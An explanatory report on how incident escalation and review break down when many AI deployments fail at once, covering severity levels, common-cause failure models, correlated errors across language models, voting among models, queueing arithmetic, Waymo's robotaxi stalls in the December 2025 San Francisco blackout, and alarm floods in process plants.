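# Escalation and Review When Many AI Deployments Fail at Once

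## How incidents are escalated, and what changes when many arrive together

Incident escalation means passing a problem from whoever notices it to someone with the authority and knowledge to act. An incident here is an event that has harmed people, property or service, or could soon do so, and that needs a response outside routine work. An escalation path is the agreed sequence of people and bodies that a problem passes through. Software companies borrowed much of the method from the Incident Command System, which firefighters set up in 1968 to manage wildfires, according to *Incident Response*, a chapter of Google's handbook for operations engineers. AI developers have similar arrangements. OpenAI lists escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations in a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

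The example throughout is an invented company that supplies the same AI model to 40 customers. Each customer runs it in its own setting, such as a hotel chain's booking assistant or a pharmacy's help line. Each running instance is a node (or deployment), and the 40 nodes together are the company's fleet. The company receives two escalations on an average day. Six reviewers are on duty at every hour, and each case takes one of them 20 minutes, which is realistic for a first look at a fault. *Agentic Observability* (2026) reports that at Adobe, engineers who knew the service took about 18 minutes to diagnose an alert by hand, and support analysts who didn't know it took about 33.

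Six reviewers can therefore clear 18 cases an hour, but they receive only two a day. Escalations take up less than 0.5% of their time, so on these numbers the company looks overstaffed.

### One incident on its way up

Suppose the hotel assistant starts to quote the wrong cancellation terms. A person or a monitoring program first has to decide that the answers are wrong and open a ticket with the name of the node, the time and an example of the fault. This step has no natural time limit and depends heavily on people. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. A monitor's ticket often names the failing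 service, which helps it reach the right team. About 9% of monitor-reported AI incidents had to move to a different team, compared with 14% of those that people reported.

The ticket goes to a first responder, who in the example is one of the six reviewers. The reviewer decides whether the fault is real, how serious it is, and whether a documented remedy is enough, such as routing the hotel's guests to human staff. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for user-facing services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. A missed page adds to the delay. PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics* says that its alerting software moves an unacknowledged incident to the next level after 30 minutes by default. A company can shorten that timeout, but PagerDuty's *Escalation Policies* warns that doing so puts more strain on the people at both levels.

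If the documented remedy fails, the reviewer calls a specialist and passes on what they have seen, tried and ruled out. The specialist decides which component is at fault and which repair to attempt. This can take hours. In one case at Google, a London engineer received a page at 6:41 one morning because customers in Europe could not set up new groups of servers. The engineer declared an incident at 7:06 and started looking for a developer at 8:22. By 9:10 a dozen people had joined the discussion and nobody had found a cause or a remedy.

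At that point a more experienced colleague took over as incident commander, the one person in charge of the response. The commander sets the order of work, assigns people to it and decides whether to take a system offline. To do this, the commander needs a short account from the responders of who is affected, what is under way and what nobody yet knows. Microsoft tells security teams handling AI incidents that the commander need not be the deepest technical expert present. Under Google's scheme, the commander hands the repair to an operations lead and the messages to a communications lead, and keeps any task not handed over. In the London case, this structure was set up more than two hours after the first page, and until then the first responders had investigated separately without coordinating. The outage lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes.

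PagerDuty had a comparable delay in October 2017, in an incident that Google's chapter also covers. An engineer received an alert at 7:53 p.m. about drifting clocks on internal time servers. Two other teams received alerts at 8:20 and 9:17. All three teams were looking at effects of the same fault, but nobody declared a major incident and called the commander until 9:49. The commander assembled the response team within six minutes.

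Most incidents end here, but a few raise questions that a commander has no authority to settle. Those go to executives or to a review committee, which judges serious cases and decides whether to restrict a system, withdraw it or return it to service. The committee needs a written account of the harm, the likely cause and the tests that the repair has passed. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, calls for leadership approval at key stages of recovery and a review meeting within one to two weeks of resolution, so work at this level can take days.

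Outside authorities are the level above the committee. The company must decide whether the event meets a legal definition and, if it does, formally notify them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, the duty to report mostly begins only after harm has occurred. The case of the hotel's cancellation terms would almost certainly never reach this level.

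### Severity levels

The severity level that the responder assigns early on mostly determines how far up the path an incident goes, and how fast. PagerDuty's *Severity Levels* defines five levels, with the lowest number for the most urgent. The last column of the table applies them to the invented fleet.

| Level | Condition | Response | Example in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-1 | Critical harm to a large number of customers, or a flaw that exposes their data | Commander, executives, public notice | Most of the 40 nodes give harmful answers |
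| SEV-2 | Many customers cannot properly use the product | Commander and a coordinated response | Fifteen nodes stop answering |
| SEV-3 | Partial loss for a minority of customers, or a fault that could grow | Urgent page to the team that runs the service | The hotel assistant quotes wrong terms |
| SEV-4 | Minor fault that leaves the product usable, such as one failed machine in a group | Low-urgency page to the same team | One node answers slowly |
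| SEV-5 | Cosmetic fault | Ticket for later | A logo appears in the wrong place |

SEV-1 and SEV-2 count as major incidents and automatically bring in a commander. A responder who is unsure between two levels should choose the more serious one and debate it afterwards. The level also determines how much risk responders may take, since a drastic repair is easier to justify when the damage is already large.

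An incident's severity level depends largely on how many people it affects. Atlassian's *Incident management for high-velocity teams* rates the same service outage SEV-1 if it hits all customers and SEV-2 if it hits some of them. For AI systems, the number of people affected is a poor guide on its own. Microsoft gives the example of a model that produces inaccurate medical information, which is more serious than the same model getting trivia wrong. If the pharmacy's node had the same fault rate as the hotel's, a sensible reviewer would rate the pharmacy's faults as more severe.

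### Responding, reviewing and reporting

People at every level of the escalation path do three jobs that are easy to confuse. Responding means limiting the harm now. Reviewing means judging the case and deciding whether the system may return to service. Reporting means telling outsiders, such as customers and regulators, about the incident.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, distinguishes incident response from reporting. Response happens in real time and aims to contain the incident. Reporting follows within a set period, usually goes one way from company to authority, and serves oversight. A body that can receive reports may not be able to act on them. The brief does not treat review as a separate job, but review has its own demands, which conflict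 with those of response and reporting. Responders have to act on thin evidence, but reviewers want the evidence intact, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to take forensic copies before they contain a fault. Those who report to the regulator want settled facts, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis of the cause will produce premature and unreliable reports.

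Larger organisations give these jobs to different people. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of labour, engineers take a model offline and the commander is accountable for that step, while communications staff handle external communication and the legal and compliance team is accountable for what they say. In the invented company, a single reviewer can switch off the hotel's assistant, check the correction and write to the customer. At two cases a day, the company may not notice that these are separate workloads.

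### Why AI incidents are harder to notice and to reproduce

Escalation depends on someone noticing the fault. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the systems that deliver language models to users, divides them into loud and silent. A loud failure, such as a crash, produces an error code that triggers an alert, and an engineer usually resolves it within hours or days. A silent failure gives a wrong answer but returns a success code and passes every standard health check, so it never enters the escalation path.

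An error can even turn into a convincing answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 silent failures in a single working system of AI agents. In one, a logging bug saved an error page where news should have been, and a language model then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, which the user received as a routine digest. According to the follow-up study, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a person reading the output as an ordinary user eventually discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures in that system. That percentage is weak evidence because it comes from about two dozen incidents in one system, but it is consistent with Microsoft's much larger records.

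An engineer who notices a fault normally tries to reproduce it. But a language model can give different outputs for the same input, partly because it picks its words with some randomness. Turning the randomness off doesn't fully solve this, as LeadDev's *Your incident response wasn't built for AI* (2026) explains. Servers process requests that arrive together as one batch. The make-up of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum very slightly different when the order changes. When two candidate words are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the choice affects every later word.

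Anthropic has published two accounts of how simultaneous failures affect an investigation. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers from 5 August, and a routine change on 29 August helped raise the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next. Users' complaints contradicted each other, the company's tests did not capture the problem, and engineers did not fix the routing bug until 4 September. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to Anthropic's coding tool in March and April 2026. Early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. One bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took over a week to confirm its cause.

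These difficulties slow the whole response. Chen and colleagues found that generative AI incidents took an average of 1.12 units of time to bring under control, compared with 0.65 for other cloud services. Microsoft does not disclose the unit. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain some of the gap.

### The update at 02:00

Suppose the invented company sends out a faulty update that reaches all 40 nodes at 02:00, and every node or its owner detects the fault at once, which is optimistic given the record above. Forty escalations arrive within about a minute, as many as usually arrive in twenty days. Everything on the escalation path still works as designed, but four assumptions behind the design no longer hold.

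The escalation path treats cases as independent. On a normal day, a reviewer who closes the hotel's case has learned nothing that the pharmacy's reviewer needs. At 02:00, the hotel's assistant is quoting wrong terms, the pharmacy's is refusing ordinary questions, and a third has begun to answer in the wrong language. Six reviewers open six tickets that look unrelated, and each starts a separate diagnosis of the same update. Anthropic's engineers faced this problem in 2025, when each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and the reports pointed to no single cause.

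It also assumes that a reviewer is free. Six reviewers can start on the first six cases immediately, but the last four cases wait until 04:00. If reviewers acknowledge a case only when they start on it, they will have acknowledged 12 by 02:30, and a 30-minute timeout will then send the other 28 to the specialists all at once. Google's staffing rule has the same weakness. Google estimates that each incident takes about six hours of work, including the write-up and follow-up repairs, so it allows at most two in a 12-hour shift. This works only if pages are spread very evenly over time. Forty separate incidents would take 240 hours. Google counts all alerts with one root cause as a single incident, which would greatly reduce that figure, but at 02:00 nobody knows that there is one root cause.

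Grading severity one customer at a time can also hide a fleet-wide incident. Each reviewer sees one customer with a partial loss of service and correctly grades it SEV-3. Forty SEV-3 grades produce forty urgent pages to the service team but no commander, although the fleet as a whole is clearly at SEV-1. Gomez and colleagues found the same problem in law when they tested escalation criteria on real cases. One case was the Grok chatbot, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. They judged that a single image might score 2 or 3 on a scale where 5 is the worst, and the whole pattern 4 or 5. Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 has a working rule for adding such cases up.

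Finally, the escalation path ends in one committee that is supposed to hear every serious case. Even one incident can overwhelm a single forum. During Google's outage in Europe, 41 people wrote 26,000 words in the shared chat, and up to four task forces worked at once. The invented company's committee has 40 customers to consider, and evidence that satisfies the hotel may not satisfy the pharmacy. If the committee convenes at 02:00 and gives each customer 15 minutes, it reaches the fortieth at 11:45.

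## Why many AI deployments fail at the same time

The faulty update at 02:00 caused a common-cause failure, in which several nodes fail from one shared cause. The same forty escalations could also come from a cascade, in which one failure causes the next, or from a coincidence, in which unrelated faults happen to overlap. Two questions about what would have happened otherwise can distinguish these three explanations.

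| Kind | Would the second node have failed if the first had not? | Would removing one event have saved both? |
|---|---|---|
| Common-cause failure | Yes | Yes |
| Cascade | No | Yes |
| Coincidence | Yes | No |

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that some passengers could not get out for up to two hours. The police blamed a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). If they were right, this was a common-cause failure, so keeping any one car moving would not have helped the others.

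ChatGPT had a cascading failure on 14 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that a routing change had sent web traffic to too small a share of the available servers. The extra load overwhelmed those servers, and some users got errors for about 40 minutes.

The best candidate for a coincidence is the morning of 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, Anthropic to an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. But SpaceXAI also apologised to other companies that use the centre, so two of the outages may be linked. Confirming a coincidence requires ruling out every shared cause, which responders will rarely manage during the event.

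### What the nodes share

A shared model is the most obvious link between deployments in a fleet. If the invented company's model misreads dates written in the American order, the hotel's assistant books the wrong night and the pharmacy's gives the wrong collection day. Such a flaw can exist from the first day and go unnoticed until an input triggers it.

Nodes also share the software and settings around the model. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible configuration update disrupted an internal service that several OpenAI products use to check who is logging in. ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface for outside developers had errors for about 50 minutes and then for another 35, according to OpenAI (2026).

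Shared infrastructure can fail even when the AI company has changed nothing. Two days earlier, failed network maintenance at an outside provider had cut traffic to and from one region, disrupting the same products. Service began to recover after three and a half hours. OpenAI (2026) reported that the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks then caused a second wave of disruption, so the common-cause failure may have become a cascade.

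Deployments that share an environment can fail together because of an event outside the fleet and its suppliers. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across several neighbourhoods. Waymo's robotaxis sent confirmation requests to the company's staff at the dead lights, all within a short period, according to The Next Web (2026).

The remaining reason deployments fail together is that one attacker can target many of them. Someone who finds a wording that makes the hotel's assistant disclose guests' bookings can try it on the other 39 nodes within minutes. An attacker can also choose when to act, and may prefer a time when the company is already busy.

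Nuclear engineers use a similar list. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook for risk analysts names four factors that link the failures of similar components: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. A shared model corresponds roughly to design and an update to maintenance, but nothing on the list corresponds to an attacker.

### The beta-factor model

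Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate how often a shared cause will strike. The beta-factor model splits the failures of each component into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Q is the rate at which one component fails, and β is the fraction of those failures whose causes affect all the components at once. In the invented fleet, two escalations a day across 40 nodes give Q = 0.05 failures per node per day. If β = 0.1, the whole fleet fails at a rate of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per day, or about once every 200 days. The other 90% of failures affect one node at a time and occur about 1.8 times a day across the fleet.

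If 40 nodes each had a 5% chance of failing on a given day, and failed independently, the chance of all 40 failing that day would be 0.05⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10⁵². Ten or more would fail on the same day only about once in 130 years.

This difference doesn't show up in the average. Over 200 days the company receives about 400 escalations whether β is 0 or 0.1, but with β = 0.1, 40 of them arrive at once. Someone who plans staffing from the average of two a day can't tell which kind of fleet they have.

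The value β = 0.1 is an assumption. The average time between all-node failures is 1/(βQ), which is 2,000 days if β = 0.01 and 100 days if β = 0.2. The company would need years of records to choose between these values, because even at β = 0.1 it would see fewer than two such failures a year.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a failure affects either one node or all of them. Suppose that over 200 days the company has 360 single failures, a cloud outage that stops 15 nodes and a bad update that stops another 25. Forty of the 400 node failures have a shared cause, so β is still 0.1, although the whole fleet never failed at once. The alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses, distinguishes these cases. It counts failure events and records the fraction that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. In this example there are 362 events, so the fractions for 15 nodes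 and for 25 nodes are each 1/362.

The Multiple Greek Letter model, common in analyses by power companies, gives the same detail using conditional probabilities. Its β is the chance that the cause of one component's failure also affects at least one other. Given that it does, γ is the chance that it affects at least two others, and further letters do the same for larger numbers of components.

This extra detail needs data. An alpha-factor model of the invented fleet has 40 fractions, and the company would have no observations for most of them. The NRC warns of the same problem with large groups of components, and accepts the beta-factor model where information on common causes is scarce. These models also usually assume that all components in a group are equally reliable, which is doubtful for 40 customers with different uses. They leave out cascades because they don't follow load from one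 node to the next.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists call the shared-model problem algorithmic monoculture, after farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. Suppose two employers choose in turn from the same applicants. If each makes its own assessment, the second evaluates the remaining applicants afresh. If both use the same ranking, the second takes the next applicant on the list, so one misjudgement can affect both hires. As a result, the two employers can make worse hires overall with the shared algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either employer's own judgement.

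A person failed by one system can also be failed by the others, which leaves them without a second chance. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examined how often different systems fail the same individuals, and found that sharing training data appeared to make this more common. It also gave a reason to expect more sharing. A large general-purpose model costs so much to build that its developer has to spread the cost over many uses.

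Monoculture has some benefits. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work showing that monoculture can help applicants find suitable matches, although it makes outcomes more variable for those at high risk of rejection. It can also help in incident response, because one repair may fix every node.

Organisations that choose their AI models independently can still make many of the same decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated this for hiring, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each employer picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants still got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of that gap is legitimate, because competent recruiters should agree about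 an unsuitable applicant. The simulation alone therefore doesn't show how often the models were wrong together.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues measured shared mistakes more directly by checking how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong option. Among 71 models on 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

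Being from the same company raised two models' agreement rate by only 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even if they had different developers and designs. The wrong answers of a Google model and a model from the company Writer matched 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection. Mistakes in the answer key would produce part of this pattern, because two models that correctly answered a question with a wrong key would be counted as sharing an error, and the most accurate models would do so most often.

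Forecasting questions avoid that problem because their answers come from later events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.78 on 414 questions whose answers the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier work on other questions.

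Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used such correlations to calculate that k models with an average error correlation of φ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated models could not raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

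All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these items are also hard for people, and the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 annotators. After Kohli allowed for difficulty, most of the gap between the panel of models and nine independent voters remained.

Correlations between pairs of models can still understate the risk that all of them fail together. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions. In the first case, A and B fail question one, A and C fail question two, B and C fail question three, and nobody fails question four. In the second case, all three fail question one, and then A, B and C each fail a different one of the remaining questions alone. In both cases each model fails two questions and each pair shares one failure, so the correlations between pairs are the same. But all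 three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the second case and on none in the first.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found this kind of excess among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

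These tests all give every model the same questions, but deployed nodes receive different ones. A shared weakness causes simultaneous incidents only if similar inputs reach many nodes at about the same time, as happened at San Francisco's dead traffic lights. None of the studies measured how often that happens, so a company can't take its β from their results.

### Using several models or vendors

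Different models can be used together by having them vote on each answer. Software engineers tried this long before language models existed and called it N-version programming. Separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the system takes the majority's output. In a well-known 1986 test, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write a missile-launch decision program, and the programs' failures were strongly correlated.

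*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the test with AI programmers. It tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million random inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

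Voting still helped in this test, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting easily suppresses the errors of a program like that, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three members share. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

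In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much voting among programs improves reliability, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain, so mixing models helps. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, which is a problem because a company most needs a second opinion when conditions are unusual.

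A vote can also do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

Having one model check another runs into the same difficulty, since the checker may share the fault that it is supposed to catch. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that both models accept as

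p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. They tested 15 open models from five families, reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one way of reading the verdicts, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

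The formula shows why. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 9.8% of them if ρ = 0.36, and 8.2% if ρ = 0.26. If the model from the other family accepts 30%, the joint figure rises from 8.2% to 10.8%, making the more diverse pair worse. A company choosing a second model should therefore consider how accurate it is before considering who made it, and test both models on its own cases.

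Voting also adds a part that every answer must pass through. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) adapted the beta-factor model to a system in which three models read chemical hazard statements from official web pages. They estimated a failure rate of 3.6% to 6.2% for the vote, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for the best model alone. If the voting program failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model. The test covered only nine substances, so the exact rates mean little, but any system of this design depends on its voting program.

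A second vendor is probably more useful against outages than against wrong answers, because two companies can run separate servers and release updates at different times. Suppose the invented company runs 20 nodes on each of two vendors' models, and all the nodes in each half fail together once in 200 days. If the halves failed independently, all 40 nodes would fail on the same day about once in 40,000 days, or 110 years, but 20 nodes would fail together about every 100 days.

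This protection shrinks quickly if the vendors have anything in common. If one in ten of the block failures comes from a cloud region that both vendors rent, all 40 nodes fail about once in 2,000 days. Such links are easy to overlook. The NRC's handbook describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which the packing failed in both the motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, even though the plant had two kinds of pump to guard against a common fault.

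Alternatively, all 40 nodes could use one vendor and switch to the other when the first fails. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching would have done little on 3 September 2026 for a customer whose backup was also down. Silent failures, which produce no error to trigger the switch, are probably a more frequent limitation. If many of the failed vendor's customers switch at once, they may also overload the backup, which turns a common-cause failure into a cascade.

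Each additional vendor also needs its own tests, instructions and repair procedures. The invented company would have to train its reviewers on both systems. If three of the six reviewers on duty knew only one vendor's model and three knew only the other's, a failure of either half of the fleet would leave three people to handle 20 escalations.

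## What happens to the queue when every node asks for help

The best-documented case so far of a fleet sending more requests than its staff could answer came when a blackout knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may also send a request to a remote assistance agent, who looks at the scene and confirms that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

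### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that some signals were dark by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m. Requests for help then rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its ride service and began parking the cars or returning them to their depots.

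The city's records show earlier problems. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, reports that firefighters had to move a Waymo car blocking the way to the burning substation, where the first unit had arrived at 2:20 p.m. Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

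A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called about it at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

The mayor, Daniel Lurie, bypassed the hotline by texting Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces his 5:46 p.m. message about a car blocking a fire truck bound for the same fire. Even this route did not reliably carry information back. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana told Lurie that every location he had reported was clear, and that her teams had cleared them before 7 and had promised to tell him.

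Driverless cars were still on the streets after Waymo suspended its service. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo did not pause at once because it was letting riders finish their trips. Cars already in traffic also needed time to get off the road.

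### What the figures count

Waymo at first refused to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It later disclosed that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly double the number of Waymo cars in the area. The 1,593 stops also include some caused by ordinary congestion, so they are not a count of unanswered requests.

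More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 required someone to fetch the car. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that roadside crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals, while SFCTA's summary of a March 2026 hearing gives at least 63. The difference may depend on how each counted cars that first responders moved. Waymo knew of two such cars, but SFMTA found at least four incidents in which first responders had recorded moving one. The city's count is probably better because its own staff moved the cars, though SFMTA believes even this count is too low because crews had more urgent work than filling in reports.

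KQED also reported that Waymo employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) specifies that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026. That is roughly one agent for every 43 cars, but nobody outside the company knows the ratio on the night of the blackout.

A shortage of staff alone may not explain the delays. If each request took one minute, 70 agents could answer 4,200 an hour. By Waymo's own count, its cars crossed just over 7,000 dark signals that whole Saturday, and they requested help at only some of them. The comparison is rough, because requests may take longer than a minute, the agents also served other cities, and one car may send several requests. Still, it gives some support to the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for ranking and assigning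 requests could cause longer delays than the lack of staff alone. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. When that happens, helping the third car in a line doesn't get it moving until someone has helped the first.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had problems. William Riggs, an engineering professor, defended the company in the article Mass Transit carried, arguing that the jams would have cleared if the cars could have crossed without the extra check. Koopman and Riggs disagree about what to change, but both think Waymo could have reduced the number of requests.

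Waymo took responsibility for its poor communication with the city, but told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. The city wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans in joint exercises. In an earlier incident, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent a total of 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting effective help, and the mayor had to text the company then too.

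By the end of January 2026, Waymo had built an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark traffic lights and could mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes the company's product director as saying that cars there no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights. At the March hearing, Waymo described more training for hotline staff and a form of triage, sorting cases by urgency and by how much help would achieve when not all can be helped at once. It did not tell the city how many people it had added.

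### Forty cases and six reviewers

Waymo's requests built up over an hour or so, and the number of requests is not public. The invented company's update at 02:00 is easier to calculate. The six reviewers start the last of the 40 cases at 04:00, and the 40 waiting times add up to 2,280 minutes, so the mean wait is 57 minutes. In general, if n cases arrive together, c reviewers are free and each case takes s minutes, the last review starts after

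(⌈n/c⌉ − 1) × s

minutes, where ⌈n/c⌉ is n/c rounded up to a whole number. Here that is (7 − 1) × 20 = 120. With twelve reviewers it is (4 − 1) × 20 = 60, and the mean wait falls to 24 minutes. Doubling the staff still leaves four customers waiting for an hour.

The average daily workload does not show this. Two cases take 40 minutes of work, and six reviewers have 8,640 minutes a day, so escalations fill 0.46% of their time. If cases arrived independently and at random, a new case would have to wait for a reviewer about once in two billion years. One reviewer would be enough for most purposes, since only one case in 36 would have to wait. A manager who planned from these figures could reasonably move the other five to different work. The remaining reviewer would then have 40 cases at 02:00 and would not start the last one until 15:00.

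Past waiting times are not a much better guide. Suppose, as in the beta-factor example, that 400 cases arrive over 200 days and 40 of them come from one fleet-wide failure. The mean wait for all 400 is 5.7 minutes and the median is zero. In most months, no case would have to wait.

The company should therefore base its staffing on the largest burst it wants to handle and the longest wait it will accept. If all 40 cases must start within 20 minutes, it needs 20 reviewers. On an average day they would spend 0.14% of their time on escalations, which is why it makes sense to keep reserve staff on call instead of on shift.

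This arithmetic holds only if waiting cases do not create more work. In San Francisco they did, because stationary cars held up other cars and dispatchers had to call again. At 02:00 the invented company has 34 cases waiting and can finish 18 an hour. If each waiting case produced one new case an hour, such as a hotel guest who needed separate help with a wrong booking, new cases would at first arrive at about 34 an hour and the queue would grow. Extra reviewers would slow the growth, but someone would also have to stop the supply of new cases. This is a strong reason to suspend a service early, as Koopman recommended, even if most of its nodes are still working.

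### Alarm floods in process plants

Oil refineries and chemical plants faced the same problem decades earlier. Their control rooms receive alarms from thousands of sensors, and one disturbance can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes. Engineers call this an alarm flood.

The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Lightning caused a fire and disturbed several units. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. Investigators from Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that operators had kept pumping liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on. The plant's designers had given 87% of its alarms high priority,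 so the ranking was almost useless to the operators. The investigators also criticised the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

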